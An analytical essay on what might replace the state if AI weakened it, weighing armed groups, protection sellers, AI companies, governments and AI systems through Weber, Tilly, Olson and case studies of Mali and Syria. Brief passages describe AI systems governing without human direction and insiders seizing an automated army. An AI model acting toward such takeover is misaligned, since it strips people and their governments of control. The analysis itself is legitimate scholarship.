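# Who would rule if AI weakened the state: bandits, protection sellers, companies, governments and AI systems

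## What a state does, and how AI could weaken it

States today control most organised force. Armies and police answer to governments, and private guards and gun owners mostly act under rules that governments wrote. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that control. If it did, some new order would probably form. It might be run by armed groups, firms that sell protection, the companies that build AI, existing governments, or AI systems themselves.

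Nobody has shown that AI will weaken states, and some writers expect it to strengthen them. We can still ask who would rule if states did weaken, without settling that dispute. We start with what a state does, because anyone who replaced one would have to take over its work or leave it undone.

### Weber's definition

The usual definition of a state comes from a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a modern state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". He argued that physical force is the means peculiar to the state, and that this means, rather than the state's aims, sets it apart from other organisations.

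Under Weber's definition, the claim to a monopoly has to succeed, so a government in exile does not qualify as a state, however good its case. The force also has to be legitimate, by which Weber meant only that people consider it so. They may do this out of tradition, devotion to a leader, or belief in the validity of the law. The monopoly covers permission to use force, so a homeowner who fights off a burglar does not break it when the state allows self-defence. In short, a monopoly on force means being the only body in a territory that can use or license violence with general acceptance.

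To maintain such a monopoly, Weber argued, a ruler needs an obedient staff and the material goods that administration and violence require. Belief in the ruler's right to command helps hold the staff together, but Weber thought the fear of losing pay and honour was decisive. People built the monopoly, so it could also be undone. In Weber's account, modern states began when monarchs took power from people who owned their own means of administration, warfare and finance, much as capitalists displaced independent producers.

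### Tilly's comparison with organised crime

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave a less flattering account of much the same history. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he put bandits, pirates, gangland rivals, police and kings on one continuum. They were hard to tell apart in early modern Europe, where kings hired bandits to raid their enemies and demobilised soldiers went back to robbery. Kings needed lords with private armies in wartime, but the same lords were a danger to them at other times. In England, the Tudors broke up the great lords' armed bands. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began razing rebel castles in the 1620s and proclaimed a royal monopoly on violence, but it took another half-century to establish one.

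Tilly distinguished protection rackets from legitimate protection by where the danger comes from. A racketeer produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". Someone who supplies a shield against a danger he has little control over is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. By Tilly's test, a government runs a racket when it invents a foreign threat, or when its own soldiers and tax collectors are the main threat to its citizens. He thought many governments did so. The test applies equally well to companies and militias, so it can help us judge whoever might replace the state.

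He divided what states do with organised violence into four activities:

- War making: eliminating or neutralising rivals outside the state's territory. It left behind armies, navies and their supporting services.
- State making: doing the same to rivals inside the territory. It left behind lasting instruments of surveillance and control.
- Protection: eliminating or neutralising the enemies of the state's clients. It left behind courts and representative assemblies, through which clients could call for the protection due to them.
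- Extraction: acquiring the means to do the other three. It left behind tax offices and accounts.

The four reinforced one another. A lord who fought well gained territory, which he taxed because fighting cost money. To tax it, he had to put down or buy off local rivals. The collectors, courts and police he created along the way made the next war easier to pay for and, in this account, became part of a national state that nobody had set out to build.

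Tilly took some of his economics from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. If a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds a year, but collects 75 million in taxes, the extra 25 million is tribute, the profit on protection. Subjects can profit too. A merchant who pays 10 pounds for safe access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, is 5 pounds ahead. How the gains divide depends on who owns the government. Citizens who truly owned it would press for low costs and low tribute. A self-interested monarch would maximise tribute. Managers who owned the government themselves, as in a military junta, would raise their own wages and take tribute on top. So it matters who would inherit a state's army and tax office, because a new owner could use them to treat the same population quite differently.

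Weber located legitimacy in the beliefs of those who obey, but Tilly preferred the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's view that an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back its decisions. If Stinchcombe is right, a new ruler could establish itself by winning over banks, generals and neighbouring governments long before it won over the public.

Tilly said his essay offered few illustrations and no real evidence. He drew the pattern from Western Europe and warned against using it to predict the future of other countries. He noted as an exception that many twentieth-century governments received their weapons from a foreign patron and could survive without building up the war-making capacity that earlier states had needed. A ruler who rented military AI from a supplier might be in a similar position.

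### Three ways AI could weaken a state

According to Weber, monarchs once took control of warfare, finance and administration. A state could lose control of these same functions.

AI could help groups other than the state use force, because it can give a small group planning and technical advice that once took a trained staff. In research published in 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its offshoots, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions had set up dedicated AI units, and one former fighter described foreign trainers demonstrating the tools to senior members on a projector, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Another said his group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send out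 smaller, better-coordinated units after forces of 200 took heavy losses. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* treats this as a gain in efficiency and not a new kind of violence, which seems right. The evidence is testimony from defectors, mostly about 2023 and 2024, and does not show how much difference the chatbots made. Attacks by one faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, but many things besides AI could explain that.

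AI could shrink government revenue, because many governments depend heavily on taxing wages. If AI did the work and the income went to the owners of the machines, governments would have to find the money elsewhere, and owners can often shift profits abroad more easily than workers can move house. Mali shows the kind of trouble that follows when a government has to fight for its revenue while another group collects taxes, although the cause there is not AI and the case doesn't show whether AI would cut a government's income. An armed group linked to al-Qaeda, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), has used economic warfare to deprive the Malian government of resources, according to the conflict monitor ACLED. JNIM attacked across the country on 25 April 2026 and three days later announced a "total siege" of the capital, Bamako, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Mali* (2026). It also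 collects taxes. In the village of Poutchi, its men call the villagers to a mosque every few months, take a share of crops and cattle, and later hand out food and medicine to the poor, as Corey-Boulet, Lewis and Crowe reported for Reuters in June 2026. An organisation that taxes, protects and judges people without being recognised as a state is a proto-state, and JNIM already does part of that work in Poutchi.

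Courts and agencies could be the weak point instead. They can handle only as many claims, appeals and applications as their staff can read. For most of history the effort of writing these kept the numbers down, and AI removes most of that effort. In June 2025 the High Court in London gave judgment on *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a damages claim in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor had relied on the results without checking them. The court caught the problem, but many such filings could overload it. If a plausible filing takes a minute to produce and an hour to check, a court can fall far behind without anyone attacking it, and people who cannot get a ruling may look for someone else to settle their disputes.

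These pressures could compound, since a government that cannot pay its judges will have slower courts. They could also have little effect overall. *AI and Leviathan*, a 2023 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between an all-seeing surveillance state and a collapse in which new organisations built around AI replace the old institutions. It draws a parallel with the English Civil War. Cheap print spread dissent, Parliament's legal controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, and within a few years the country had executed its king. But by Tilly's account, English taxes and public debt rose enormously from the seventeenth century onward, so the state could extract far more after the turmoil than before it.

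AI might also help weak governments directly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could reduce corruption and improve record keeping and coordination in fragile states, but calls this speculative. The effect would depend largely on whether AI helped officials with oversight or replaced them.

### Weakened, captured and absent states

"The state loses its grip" can describe three quite different situations, and different actors would gain from each.

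A weakened state still commands forces and collects taxes but no longer has a monopoly on force. In Mali today, the government has an army and Russian fighters on its side, but it has to share the use of force with others. After heavy casualties, the high command began formalising its ties with militias that were already fighting the jihadists, according to Africa Intelligence's *With its northern offensive underway, Bamako seeks to bring armed groups onside* (2026). Tilly's kings were in a similar position, because they could not fight a war without their lords' private armies. Anyone with fighters to offer or safety to sell gains from this kind of weakness, including people who are nominally on the government's side.

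A captured state may look stronger than before. The army obeys and the taxes come in, but the people who lawfully hold office no longer decide what happens. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a version in which officials keep their formal authority while machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. A minister might be free to sign any order, for example, but the systems would carry out only some of them. According to the paper, AI can raise a state's capacity while making its leaders dependent on the agents and companies that provide it. Capture therefore favours insiders and suppliers. An armed group in the countryside gains little and may face a more effective state.

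*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI's power doesn't come from law or the state or need their authorisation, and that it increasingly bypasses the state except when the state is a customer. That would put AI outside Weber's scheme altogether. This seems overstated as a description of the present. Data centres stand on some state's territory and draw power from a grid, and for now a government with a working police force can send officers into them.

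An absent state exercises no effective force in at least some part of its territory. When a government withdraws, others usually move in and use force themselves, so the result is usually not what Weber called anarchy, a condition in which no institution uses violence. The state may also continue to exist on paper. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) describes how a state's diplomatic standing can advance without the institutions that statehood normally presupposes. A country could keep its embassies while its government controlled little beyond the capital. Because an absent state has no working administration to seize, the advantage goes to whoever can build one or bring their own.

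### The candidates for power

There are five main candidates to rule if AI weakened the state. Armed groups could take territory and then govern it, and the economist Mancur Olson's theory of bandits explains why some might prefer regular taxes to plunder. Protection sellers, such as security firms and mafias, could turn paying customers into subjects. AI companies could rule because everyone else depended on their systems, or because they had acquired their own armed force. Existing governments, or factions inside them, could use AI to keep control or seize it from their colleagues. AI systems could end up governing without any person directing them.

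An actor in any of these groups is AI-enabled if its power to coerce or govern rests largely on AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how several of these groups could use an automated army. Insiders, leaders already in office, or staff at the companies that built the army could take it over, and the paper adds that a non-state actor might even build one from scratch. Groups can also ally with each other, as Mali's army and militias have done.

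It is also possible that no single group wins control. In October 2026 the village of Sounga, near the Malian town of Djenné, was still holding out against JNIM after the villages around it had submitted. Its fighters were traditional hunters known as dozos, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Neighbouring villages therefore lived under different armed authorities, while a national government in Bamako claimed to rule them all. Such a patchwork does not have to give way quickly to a single ruler. Tilly pointed out that every European government before the French Revolution ruled through local magnates, who had some access to force and wide discretion in their own areas.

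## The view that an armed group would settle down and tax

Armed groups often live by plunder at first. Some later take territory, collect regular taxes and keep order, as JNIM does in parts of Mali. In the best-known explanation for this change, Mancur Olson argued that a greedy leader with enough armed men can earn more by governing people than by robbing them. Nobody has to agree to the arrangement, and the leader doesn't have to mean well. If Olson was right, an armed group could replace a weakened state for profit alone.

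### Why a bandit would stay

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, observed that people have little reason to produce anything if they expect thieves to take it, so everyone could gain from a peaceful order. In a band of 50 or 100 people, the members can often agree to keep the peace, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can see whether the others are doing their part. In a society of a million, someone who helps to keep the peace gets only about a millionth of the benefit of their own effort. Olson concluded that large populations do not get order by agreement, and he said no one had ever found one that did.

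He thought they got it from bandits instead. A roving bandit plunders a place and moves on. If he leaves a farmer some seed grain, the next gang will probably take it, so he gains nothing by holding back. Where many gangs do this, farmers have no reason to grow or store anything a gang could steal. Output collapses, and the bandits end up poor along with everyone else.

Suppose one bandit drives out the others and stays. If this stationary bandit takes everything this year, he will find very little next year. If he takes a regular share and lets people keep the rest, they have a reason to plant, save and invest. He then ends up with more, because he collects a smaller share of a much larger output. He also benefits from stopping anyone else from robbing or killing his subjects, since they all pay him tax.

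The same reasoning gives the ruler a motive to spend money on his subjects. Olson called a ruler's stake in a society's output an encompassing interest when it is large enough that harm to the society also hurts the ruler. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in income gains one dollar each time income rises by three. He will therefore pay for roads or courts until the last dollar he spends raises income by three dollars. More spending would benefit his subjects but not him. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

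All of this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, so his incentives are close to those of a roving bandit.

### Feng Yuxiang and White Wolf

Olson said he found the answer by chance while reading about Feng Yuxiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. But Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, and Olson credited him with defeating a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because a thief who leaves might seem better than one who stays.

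The example is a poor one, and *The Demand and Supply of Protection* (Yu, Chen and Lai, 2017) calls it "ahistorical". Feng fought White Wolf in 1914 as an officer under the Peking government's command, several years before he became a warlord. By his own account, his troops fired 200,000 rounds and caused only 200 casualties. He rarely stayed anywhere long enough to collect much tax. In 1921, when he had trouble feeding his men, he stopped a train carrying government revenue and took the money.

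The rest of the warlord period, from 1916 to 1930, gives Olson mixed support. China had more than 200 such generals, and most moved around as alliances and front lines shifted. Taxes and military spending generally rose, and historians tend to think the warlords harmed the economy. A partial exception was Manchuria, where industry grew rapidly for a time under Chang Tso-lin, one of the few warlords who stayed in one place. Olson would have predicted this, but one region cannot establish his theory. Feng's career also fits the theory, though not in the way Olson intended, because it shows how a commander behaves when he cannot count on next year's taxes.

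### How much a ruler would take

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire later worked out how heavily a self-interested ruler would tax. As a simple example, suppose a territory's output is 1 with no tax, and people produce less as the tax rate *t* rises, so output is 1 − *t*. At a tax rate of 20%, output is 0.8 and the ruler collects 0.16. At 80%, output is 0.2 and he again collects 0.16.

A ruler who lives only on tax sets the tax rate *t* to maximise his revenue, *t*(1 − *t*). He stops at 50%, where output is 0.5 and he collects 0.25, because a higher rate would bring in less money.

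Now suppose that the rulers also own farms and businesses, and that they earn a share *F* of all market income. They receive the tax, *t*(1 − *t*), plus their share of what is left after tax, *F*(1 − *t*)(1 − *t*). Raising the tax rate slightly changes the total at a rate of 1 − 2*F* − 2(1 − *F*)*t*. The best rate for them is the one at which this equals zero:

*t* = (1 − 2*F*) / (2(1 − *F*))

| Share of market income the rulers earn (*F*) | Tax rate they choose | Total output | Income left for everyone else |
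|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The rulers in the lower rows are as selfish as those at the top. They tax less because a tax that shrinks the economy also shrinks their own earnings. Once they earn half of all market income, they lose more from any tax than they gain. Public goods such as roads and policing are not included in this example, but these rulers would still collect enough tax to pay for them. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, found the same tendency in a fuller model, in which a ruling group with broad enough ownership stops taking money for itself.

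McGuire also found that a selfish autocrat may invest more in public goods than a benevolent ruler would. The autocrat's heavy taxes can shrink the economy so much that the autocrat spends more on public goods to recover part of the loss. Good roads are therefore weak evidence that a ruler cares about the public.

The exact percentages depend on the assumption that output falls in a straight line as taxes rise. The larger problem is that the model omits the main difficulties an armed group would face. As McGuire acknowledged, his ruler spends nothing to stay in power and holds it indefinitely. The ruler also has no quarrels inside his government, knows exactly how people will respond to a tax, and collects taxes at no cost. In the example above, a ruler can collect at most 0.25, so if his soldiers and tax collectors cost 0.30, he cannot govern at a profit and may do better by raiding.

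### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria

A recent Syrian case is a better test than Feng. Jabhat al-Nusra, a jihadist group, split from the Islamic State's Iraqi predecessor in 2013 and left al-Qaeda in 2016. In January 2017 it merged with other rebels to form Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government less than eight years later.

HTS's income changed much as Olson's theory would predict. In *The Economics of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, Al-Zaraee and Shaar (2021) estimate that the group had taken at least $149 million in spoils from the government and other rebels by early 2018, and at least $94 million from prisoner exchanges. In mid-2017 it seized Bab al-Hawa, the main crossing between Turkey and the north-western province of Idlib. They estimate that the crossing brought in $10–15 million a month, or $120–180 million a year, about as much as all the spoils they could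 count.

To keep this income, HTS had to defeat its competitors. It fought its main rival, Ahrar al-Sham, from 2017 and controlled the whole province by 10 January 2019, according to STJ's *Fact Sheet*. In 2020 it defeated Hurras al-Din, which al-Qaeda loyalists had formed after leaving HTS, according to the research project Mapping Militants. *The end of Jihadi Salafism?* (Drevon and Haenni, 2025) describes how HTS took over its rivals' courts and prisons but let many of the weaker groups keep their fighters. HTS had begun to permit other groups to use force, as a state does in Weber's definition.

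HTS also created a civil administration, the Syrian Salvation Government, in November 2017. It began with ten ministries and later had 11. A separate body of 350 people connected the ministries with HTS's leaders and enforced decisions locally. HTS had few administrators of its own, so it gave much of the work to educated townspeople and left many health and education services to foreign organisations and charities. Tax officials waited at the olive presses each autumn and took at least 5% of the oil, even in bad years, according to The Irish Times' *How will Hayat Tahrir al-Sham rule Syria?* (2024).

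A rate of 5% is far below the 50% in the simple model, but farmers also paid in other ways. HTS charged fees at crossings and checkpoints, and its affiliates controlled the supply of fuel and internet access. HTS published no accounts, so we cannot tell how close the total came to the most it could have collected. It responded to complaints to a limited extent. In late 2020, as resentment grew over its fuel monopoly, two more companies entered the market, but Al-Zaraee and Shaar report that people believed HTS owned those too.

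Olson's theory gives a stationary bandit a reason to protect people who produce something for him, but no reason to protect anyone else. HTS's treatment of property shows this limit. Between late 2018 and late 2019, HTS seized at least 550 houses and shops from displaced Christians in Idlib city. In September 2020 it took about 500 more properties from government soldiers, state employees and members of Assad's party. It usually gave them to its commanders as bonuses. Many of the owners had fled or worked for the enemy, so HTS had little future tax to lose by robbing them.

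Researchers disagree about how much HTS changed. Al-Zaraee and Shaar think the Salvation Government only gave legal cover to a takeover of the economy. Drevon and Haenni, who did fieldwork in the area between 2019 and 2024, think governing transformed the group, even though its leaders' original aim was to hold on to power. Both could be right, since Olson expected rulers to provide order for selfish reasons.

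Control of territory also helped HTS build weapons. Its drone unit, the Al-Shaheen Brigade, worked in houses, garages and converted schools, and made some parts with 3D printers. Dass (2024), in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*, argues that holding north-western Syria gave the group a safe place to experiment and a route for importing components. During HTS's final offensive, the unit carried out up to 20 strikes a day. But McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, attributes the group's rapid advance mainly to its professional fighters and the weakness of Assad's forces, with drones in a supporting role. This seems right, since drones cannot occupy a city.

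The offensive began on 27 November 2024 and reached Damascus on 8 December. HTS, which had governed a province of about 3.5 million people, then had to govern a country of more than 23 million. It formally dissolved in January 2025, but its members and former Salvation Government officials received important posts in the cabinet announced that March, according to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. Anadolu Ajansı's *Suriye'de Baas rejiminin devrilmesinin üzerinden iki yıl geçti* (2026) reports that the interim constitution provides for a five-year transition before general elections.

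Sharaa did not inherit a monopoly on force. After his first hundred days, more than a third of Syria was outside his control and many towns governed themselves, according to *Syria in Transition*. In March 2025, an uprising by Assad loyalists on the coast led to mass killings of Alawite civilians. In February 2026, truck owners and drivers held a national strike and demonstrated on major roads (Heller 2026, *Road Warriors*). The Islamic State still carried out a deadly attack in the north-east in late November 2026 (Lister 2026, *Syria Weekly*). Brookings' *Assessing Syria's fragile transition* (2026) finds the transition "showing signs of strain". Still, Sharaa remained president on the second anniversary of Assad's fall, longer than many people would have expected a former al-Qaeda commander to last.

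### Why HTS beat its rivals

Money from the Bab al-Hawa border crossing clearly helped HTS, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Ahrar al-Sham had a presence there first and lost it. HTS seems to have been better at using revenue to build an organisation that followed orders.

Regular pay kept HTS's fighters loyal and reduced looting. In 2018 HTS broke up the regional units whose commanders and clerics had run local affairs, and replaced many of them with younger administrators. In 2021 it opened a military college, where officers who had defected from Assad's army helped train its fighters. The instructors used Western manuals found online and tried to follow British doctrine. Drevon and Haenni argue that governing itself helped the leaders centralise power, because new rules and offices gave them a way to push out people who resisted.

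HTS was also willing to change its commitments. Leaving al-Qaeda made it easier for other rebels to work with HTS and for Turkey to tolerate it. Hurras al-Din kept its allegiance to al-Qaeda, which brought it little benefit and made it a target for American drones. HTS's leaders also planned for the long term. In 2021 Sharaa told tribal leaders that every institution they built was "a step toward Damascus", as War on the Rocks reports.

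Luck and outside help mattered too. Turkey had at least 10,000 troops in Idlib and supplied the province with basic services such as water and electricity. Turkish-backed rebels joined the march on Damascus. We also can't firmly conclude that regular pay and a training college helped HTS win without knowing how many losing groups had them.

### Objections to the theory

No one can hold a territory by himself, although Olson describes a ruler who acts alone. Yu and colleagues point out that a warlord who neglected his soldiers would soon lose his power base. HTS had the same problem, which helps explain why it gave seized houses to its commanders. As president, Sharaa has also brought in former rivals. The Kurdish leader Mazloum Abdi, whose forces had run much of the north-east, is now a presidential adviser, according to Naharnet's *Syria president vows to rebuild country, two years after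 Assad's fall* (2026).

The model can partly account for this if we treat the ruler as a group. The taxes the group prefers then depend on how its members make a living. Allies who own farms or shops raise the group's share of market income, so they have a reason to want lower taxes, but those who live on the ruler's gifts want him to take more, even if the economy suffers. A ruler who needs allies may therefore be better or worse for his subjects than one who does not.

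Ideology poses a more serious problem. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which is hard to reconcile with Stalin or Mao. Both men held power securely for decades, yet their policies caused famines that killed millions of the people who produced their revenue. A settled fanatic whose subjects cannot leave does more damage than a roving bandit. Olson admitted that pure self-interest was a "caricature", but thought his results would probably survive more realistic assumptions. He also noted that autocrats spend heavily on military power and prestige, which explains why a ruler might extract as much as possible but not why he would destroy his own tax base.

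The example of HTS suggests that an armed group can compromise on ideology when its survival depends on it. The Salvation Government tried to stop women from leaving home without a male guardian, then gave up when the public resisted. HTS's leaders still had to move carefully, because they might have lost their fighters if they had dropped the group's beliefs overnight. They brought hardline preachers into the organisation, restricted what the preachers could say in public, and expelled some who broke the rules. Olson's incentives are real, but people in armed groups also want other things, and some will ignore the incentives.

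Another objection is that most armed groups never become states. None of China's 200 or so warlords founded a lasting one. The Communists ended up ruling the country, and Yu and colleagues note that they kept moving until they had conquered it. Olson's argument doesn't require most groups to succeed, because one winner in each territory is enough to end roving banditry there. But he didn't estimate how long that would take or how often it would fail. Armed groups that have settled have often done so around something they could easily tax, such as a border crossing in Idlib or certain mines in eastern Congo.

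Olson also considered what happens when no group can defeat the others. If each group has its own area, the result may be a set of small autocracies. If the groups live mixed together, their leaders may agree to share power, which he thought was how democracy began in England after 1689. An armed group settling down is therefore one of several possible results, and it depends on one side being clearly stronger than the others.

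### What AI would change for an armed group

The size of HTS gives a rough idea of how many people it takes to hold a small territory. The Irish Times reported that experts put its core force at about 10,000 to 15,000 fighters, with a similar number of reservists. HTS also needed ministry staff, customs officers and men posted at olive presses. It had to pay, train and supervise all of them, and its ministers had to consult the leadership before making decisions in meetings with aid organisations.

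AI could reduce these numbers. Software could check customs declarations, estimate harvests from satellite images and draft permits, and it could help a few leaders review far more decisions. Autonomous drones could guard a front line with fewer soldiers. HTS's drones had human pilots, so they do not show how far this could go. Some work would be hard to automate. Even if a program calculated how much oil a farmer owed, someone would still have to go to the press and take it. AI would probably save the most labour where goods or payments already pass through a few points.

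In the simple model, a ruler could collect at most 0.25, which would not cover the 0.30 cost of soldiers and clerks. If AI cut that cost to 0.10, ruling would become profitable. Some groups that now raid might settle, and smaller groups might be able to hold territory. To that extent, AI would make Olson's story more likely.

AI could also make the resulting ruler worse. Suppose a ruling group includes thousands of officers and officials whose families earn 25% of market income. It would choose a tax rate of 33%. If AI let a handful of commanders replace those people and live only on tax, the commanders would choose 50%, and output would fall by a quarter. HTS relied on educated townspeople partly because it could not run a province without them. A group with capable AI might not need to give such people any say.

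An armed group's enemies would have AI too. Corrupt officers in Assad's army sold weapons to HTS, but a government that relied more on machines would have fewer officers for rebels to bribe. An armed group might also depend on whoever supplied its AI. When HTS seized the Bab al-Hawa border crossing, Turkey announced restrictions on trade through it, and HTS responded by leaving the previous civilian managers formally in charge. A company that rented AI to an armed group could similarly cut off the service. A group that ran its own copy of a model would be harder to cut off, but it would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain the system.

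## The view that sellers of protection would become rulers

Rulers could also start out by selling protection, whereas Olson's bandit takes power first and protects people afterwards. If police and courts stopped working, shopkeepers and landowners would pay for guards, and the most successful ones might end up governing their customers. Mafias and security firms have sold protection where states were weak, and companies that sell defence against AI attacks could do the same.

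### Why protection is an unusual good

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that protection is worth much less when someone else has a stronger protector. A loaf of bread feeds you just as well if another baker makes a better one, but customers of a weaker protector lose their disputes with customers of a stronger one, so they have a good reason to switch.

Protection is also unusual because its sellers can rob customers with the same weapons they use to guard them. Skaperdas argues that if Brinks, a security company that handles other people's valuables, did not face lawsuits and jail, only social norms would stop it from extorting its clients. Without a working state, little would stop a seller of protection from running the kind of racket that Tilly described.

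Private protectors usually compete by fighting over territory rather than by cutting prices as bakers do, according to the economists Konrad and Skaperdas (2010) in *The market for protection and the origin of the state*. The price they charge then depends on how well their customers could resist. A protector's promise to charge less is hard to believe if he could raise the price whenever he liked.

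### Nozick's path to a state

Nozick asked whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He began with people who have no government and agree to defend their neighbours. Being on call is inconvenient, so some people set up agencies that do the work for a fee. Eventually, a client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the agencies disagree about who is right.

If two protection agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, each ends up with its own territory. If they are evenly matched, fighting harms both and settles nothing, so they agree to obey a common judge and become parts of one system. In each case, a single agency or federation comes to dominate each area, although nobody planned it.

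Some people will still prefer to enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick thought that anyone could rightfully resist such methods, but that only the dominant agency would be strong enough to do it everywhere. The ban leaves these people less able to defend themselves, so the agency owes them compensation, which it can provide most cheaply by protecting them too. The agency then protects everyone in the territory and decides who may use force there, which makes it a minimal state.

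The argument is fairly plausible up to the point where one agency becomes dominant, because customers gain by joining the strongest agency. The step from dominance to legitimacy is much weaker, because the agency decides whose methods are reliable, including its own, and nobody can make it pay the compensation. *State building in historical perspective* (Boix, 2014) raises this problem for contract theories of the state in general, because a ruler with a monopoly on force has little reason to keep his side of the bargain.

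Nozick could reply that he meant only to show that a rightful state is possible. By his own standard, an agency that refused to compensate people would not be legitimate. That is a fair defence of his philosophy, but it gives customers no reason to expect a rightful ruler. The agency might still become legitimate in Weber's sense if people came to accept its rule.

### What happens when customers cannot leave

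Nozick's clients can change agencies. Konrad and Skaperdas studied what happens when they cannot, as with peasants who are tied to their land.

In their model, each person chooses to be a peasant or a bandit. Peasants divide one unit of effort between farming and guarding their crops. In the simplest example, a peasant who spends a share *x* on guarding produces 1 − *x* and keeps a share *x* of it, ending up with *x*(1 − *x*). Peasants do best by splitting their effort equally, which leaves them with 0.25 each. People switch between farming and banditry until both leave them equally well off. This happens when half of them are bandits, and output is then 0.25 per person. If nobody stole, everyone could farm full time and output would be 1 per person.

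People need fewer resources to protect themselves if they do it together. In the example, if every peasant puts 0.25 into a shared guard, each is as safe as if they had put 0.5 into protecting themselves alone. A single ruler can profit from this. He hires one guard for every four peasants, which ends banditry, and takes whatever the peasants could not have kept from bandits. The peasants are no better off, but 80% of people now farm. Output rises to 0.40 per person, and the ruler keeps the gain.

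Such profits attract competitors. Each new lord hires warriors to win peasants from the others. A peasant yields 0.25 in tribute and costs about 0.06 to guard, so controlling one is worth about 0.19. When there are many lords, they spend nearly all of this on fighting each other. A warrior costs 0.25, the amount he could earn by farming, so 0.19 pays for three-quarters of a warrior. Each peasant therefore supports a quarter of a guard and three-quarters of a warrior, so half the population farms, as in anarchy.

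| Arrangement | Share of people who farm | Output per person | What each peasant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Self-governing groups of ten, with no lords | 52% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One ruler | 80% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Many competing lords | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These figures leave out the rulers and their personal staff. The lords waste even more when a few extra warriors win a lot of territory, a feature of conflict the economist Jack Hirshleifer had studied.

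Self-governing groups are best for their members, but they tend to spend too little on shared protection. In a group of ten, a member who contributes gives up the full amount but gets only a tenth of the benefit. The problem is less severe in smaller groups. With the same formulas, each member would keep 0.35 in a group of two, compared with barely more than 0.25 in a group of 100.

Once lords appear, small groups have to fight to stay independent. In the example, when two lords are nearby, each citizen spends half of their effort on war and ends up worse off than a lord's peasant, so people have no reason to form such a group. Konrad and Skaperdas conclude that competing predatory rulers are the most likely lasting outcome.

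They found no example in which a self-governing state survived among lords, but they did not prove that none exists. They name the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy as possible exceptions to the rule of autocrats. The citizens in their model have to fight in person, and might do better by hiring soldiers at the low wage that lords pay. The result for lords depends on newcomers being able to enter, because a lord who could keep them out would spend much less on fighting.

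Even a single ruler can leave people worse off than they would be in anarchy. If he is better than bandits at taking crops, peasants guard them more. In another of the paper's examples, peasants put two-thirds of their effort into guarding and keep only 0.15. Total output is lower than in anarchy if the ruler's personal staff exceeds a sixth of the population. Olson was too optimistic about this because he paid little attention to how people protect their property from a ruler.

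### The Sicilian mafia

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the mafia's main business was selling protection. *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak* (Volkov, 1998) summarizes his argument. Sicilians in the nineteenth century had little trust in one another, so they wanted guarantees, which former soldiers and guards from feudal estates could supply. Lemon growers near Palermo were among the early customers. Their trees took years to bear fruit and needed constant irrigation, so a vandal could destroy a large investment.

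This helps to explain where the mafia began, but not why it spread through the countryside in the 1890s. Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca (2019), in *Weak States*, argue that landowners hired it to fight socialist peasants. The Peasant Fasci, part of Italy's first mass socialist movement, demanded higher wages, longer leases and land. In 1893 a drought cut the harvest by about half, and the movement grew quickly. The government in Rome hesitated to suppress the Fasci, so landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the mafia. At a rally in Caltavuturo in January 1893, mafiosi started shooting, soldiers then fired into the crowd, and 11 peasants died.

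The drought was worse in some places than others, so the researchers could use rainfall to test their explanation. They compared spring rainfall in 1893 with the mafia's strength in 1900, which they scored from 0 to 3 using a police inspector's map. Where the drought was severe, Peasant Fasci were more likely to form and the mafia was more likely to spread. Rainfall in other years had no similar effect. In an earlier version of the study, which VoxEU summarises, the presence of a Peasant Fascio raised the mafia's score by 1.5 points. The fight against the movement may have accounted for as much as 37% of the mafia's strength in 1900.

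These estimates assume that the drought affected the mafia only through the peasant movement. But hunger could also have increased theft, and so the demand for guards. The accounts of mafiosi shooting at rallies still make the main explanation convincing.

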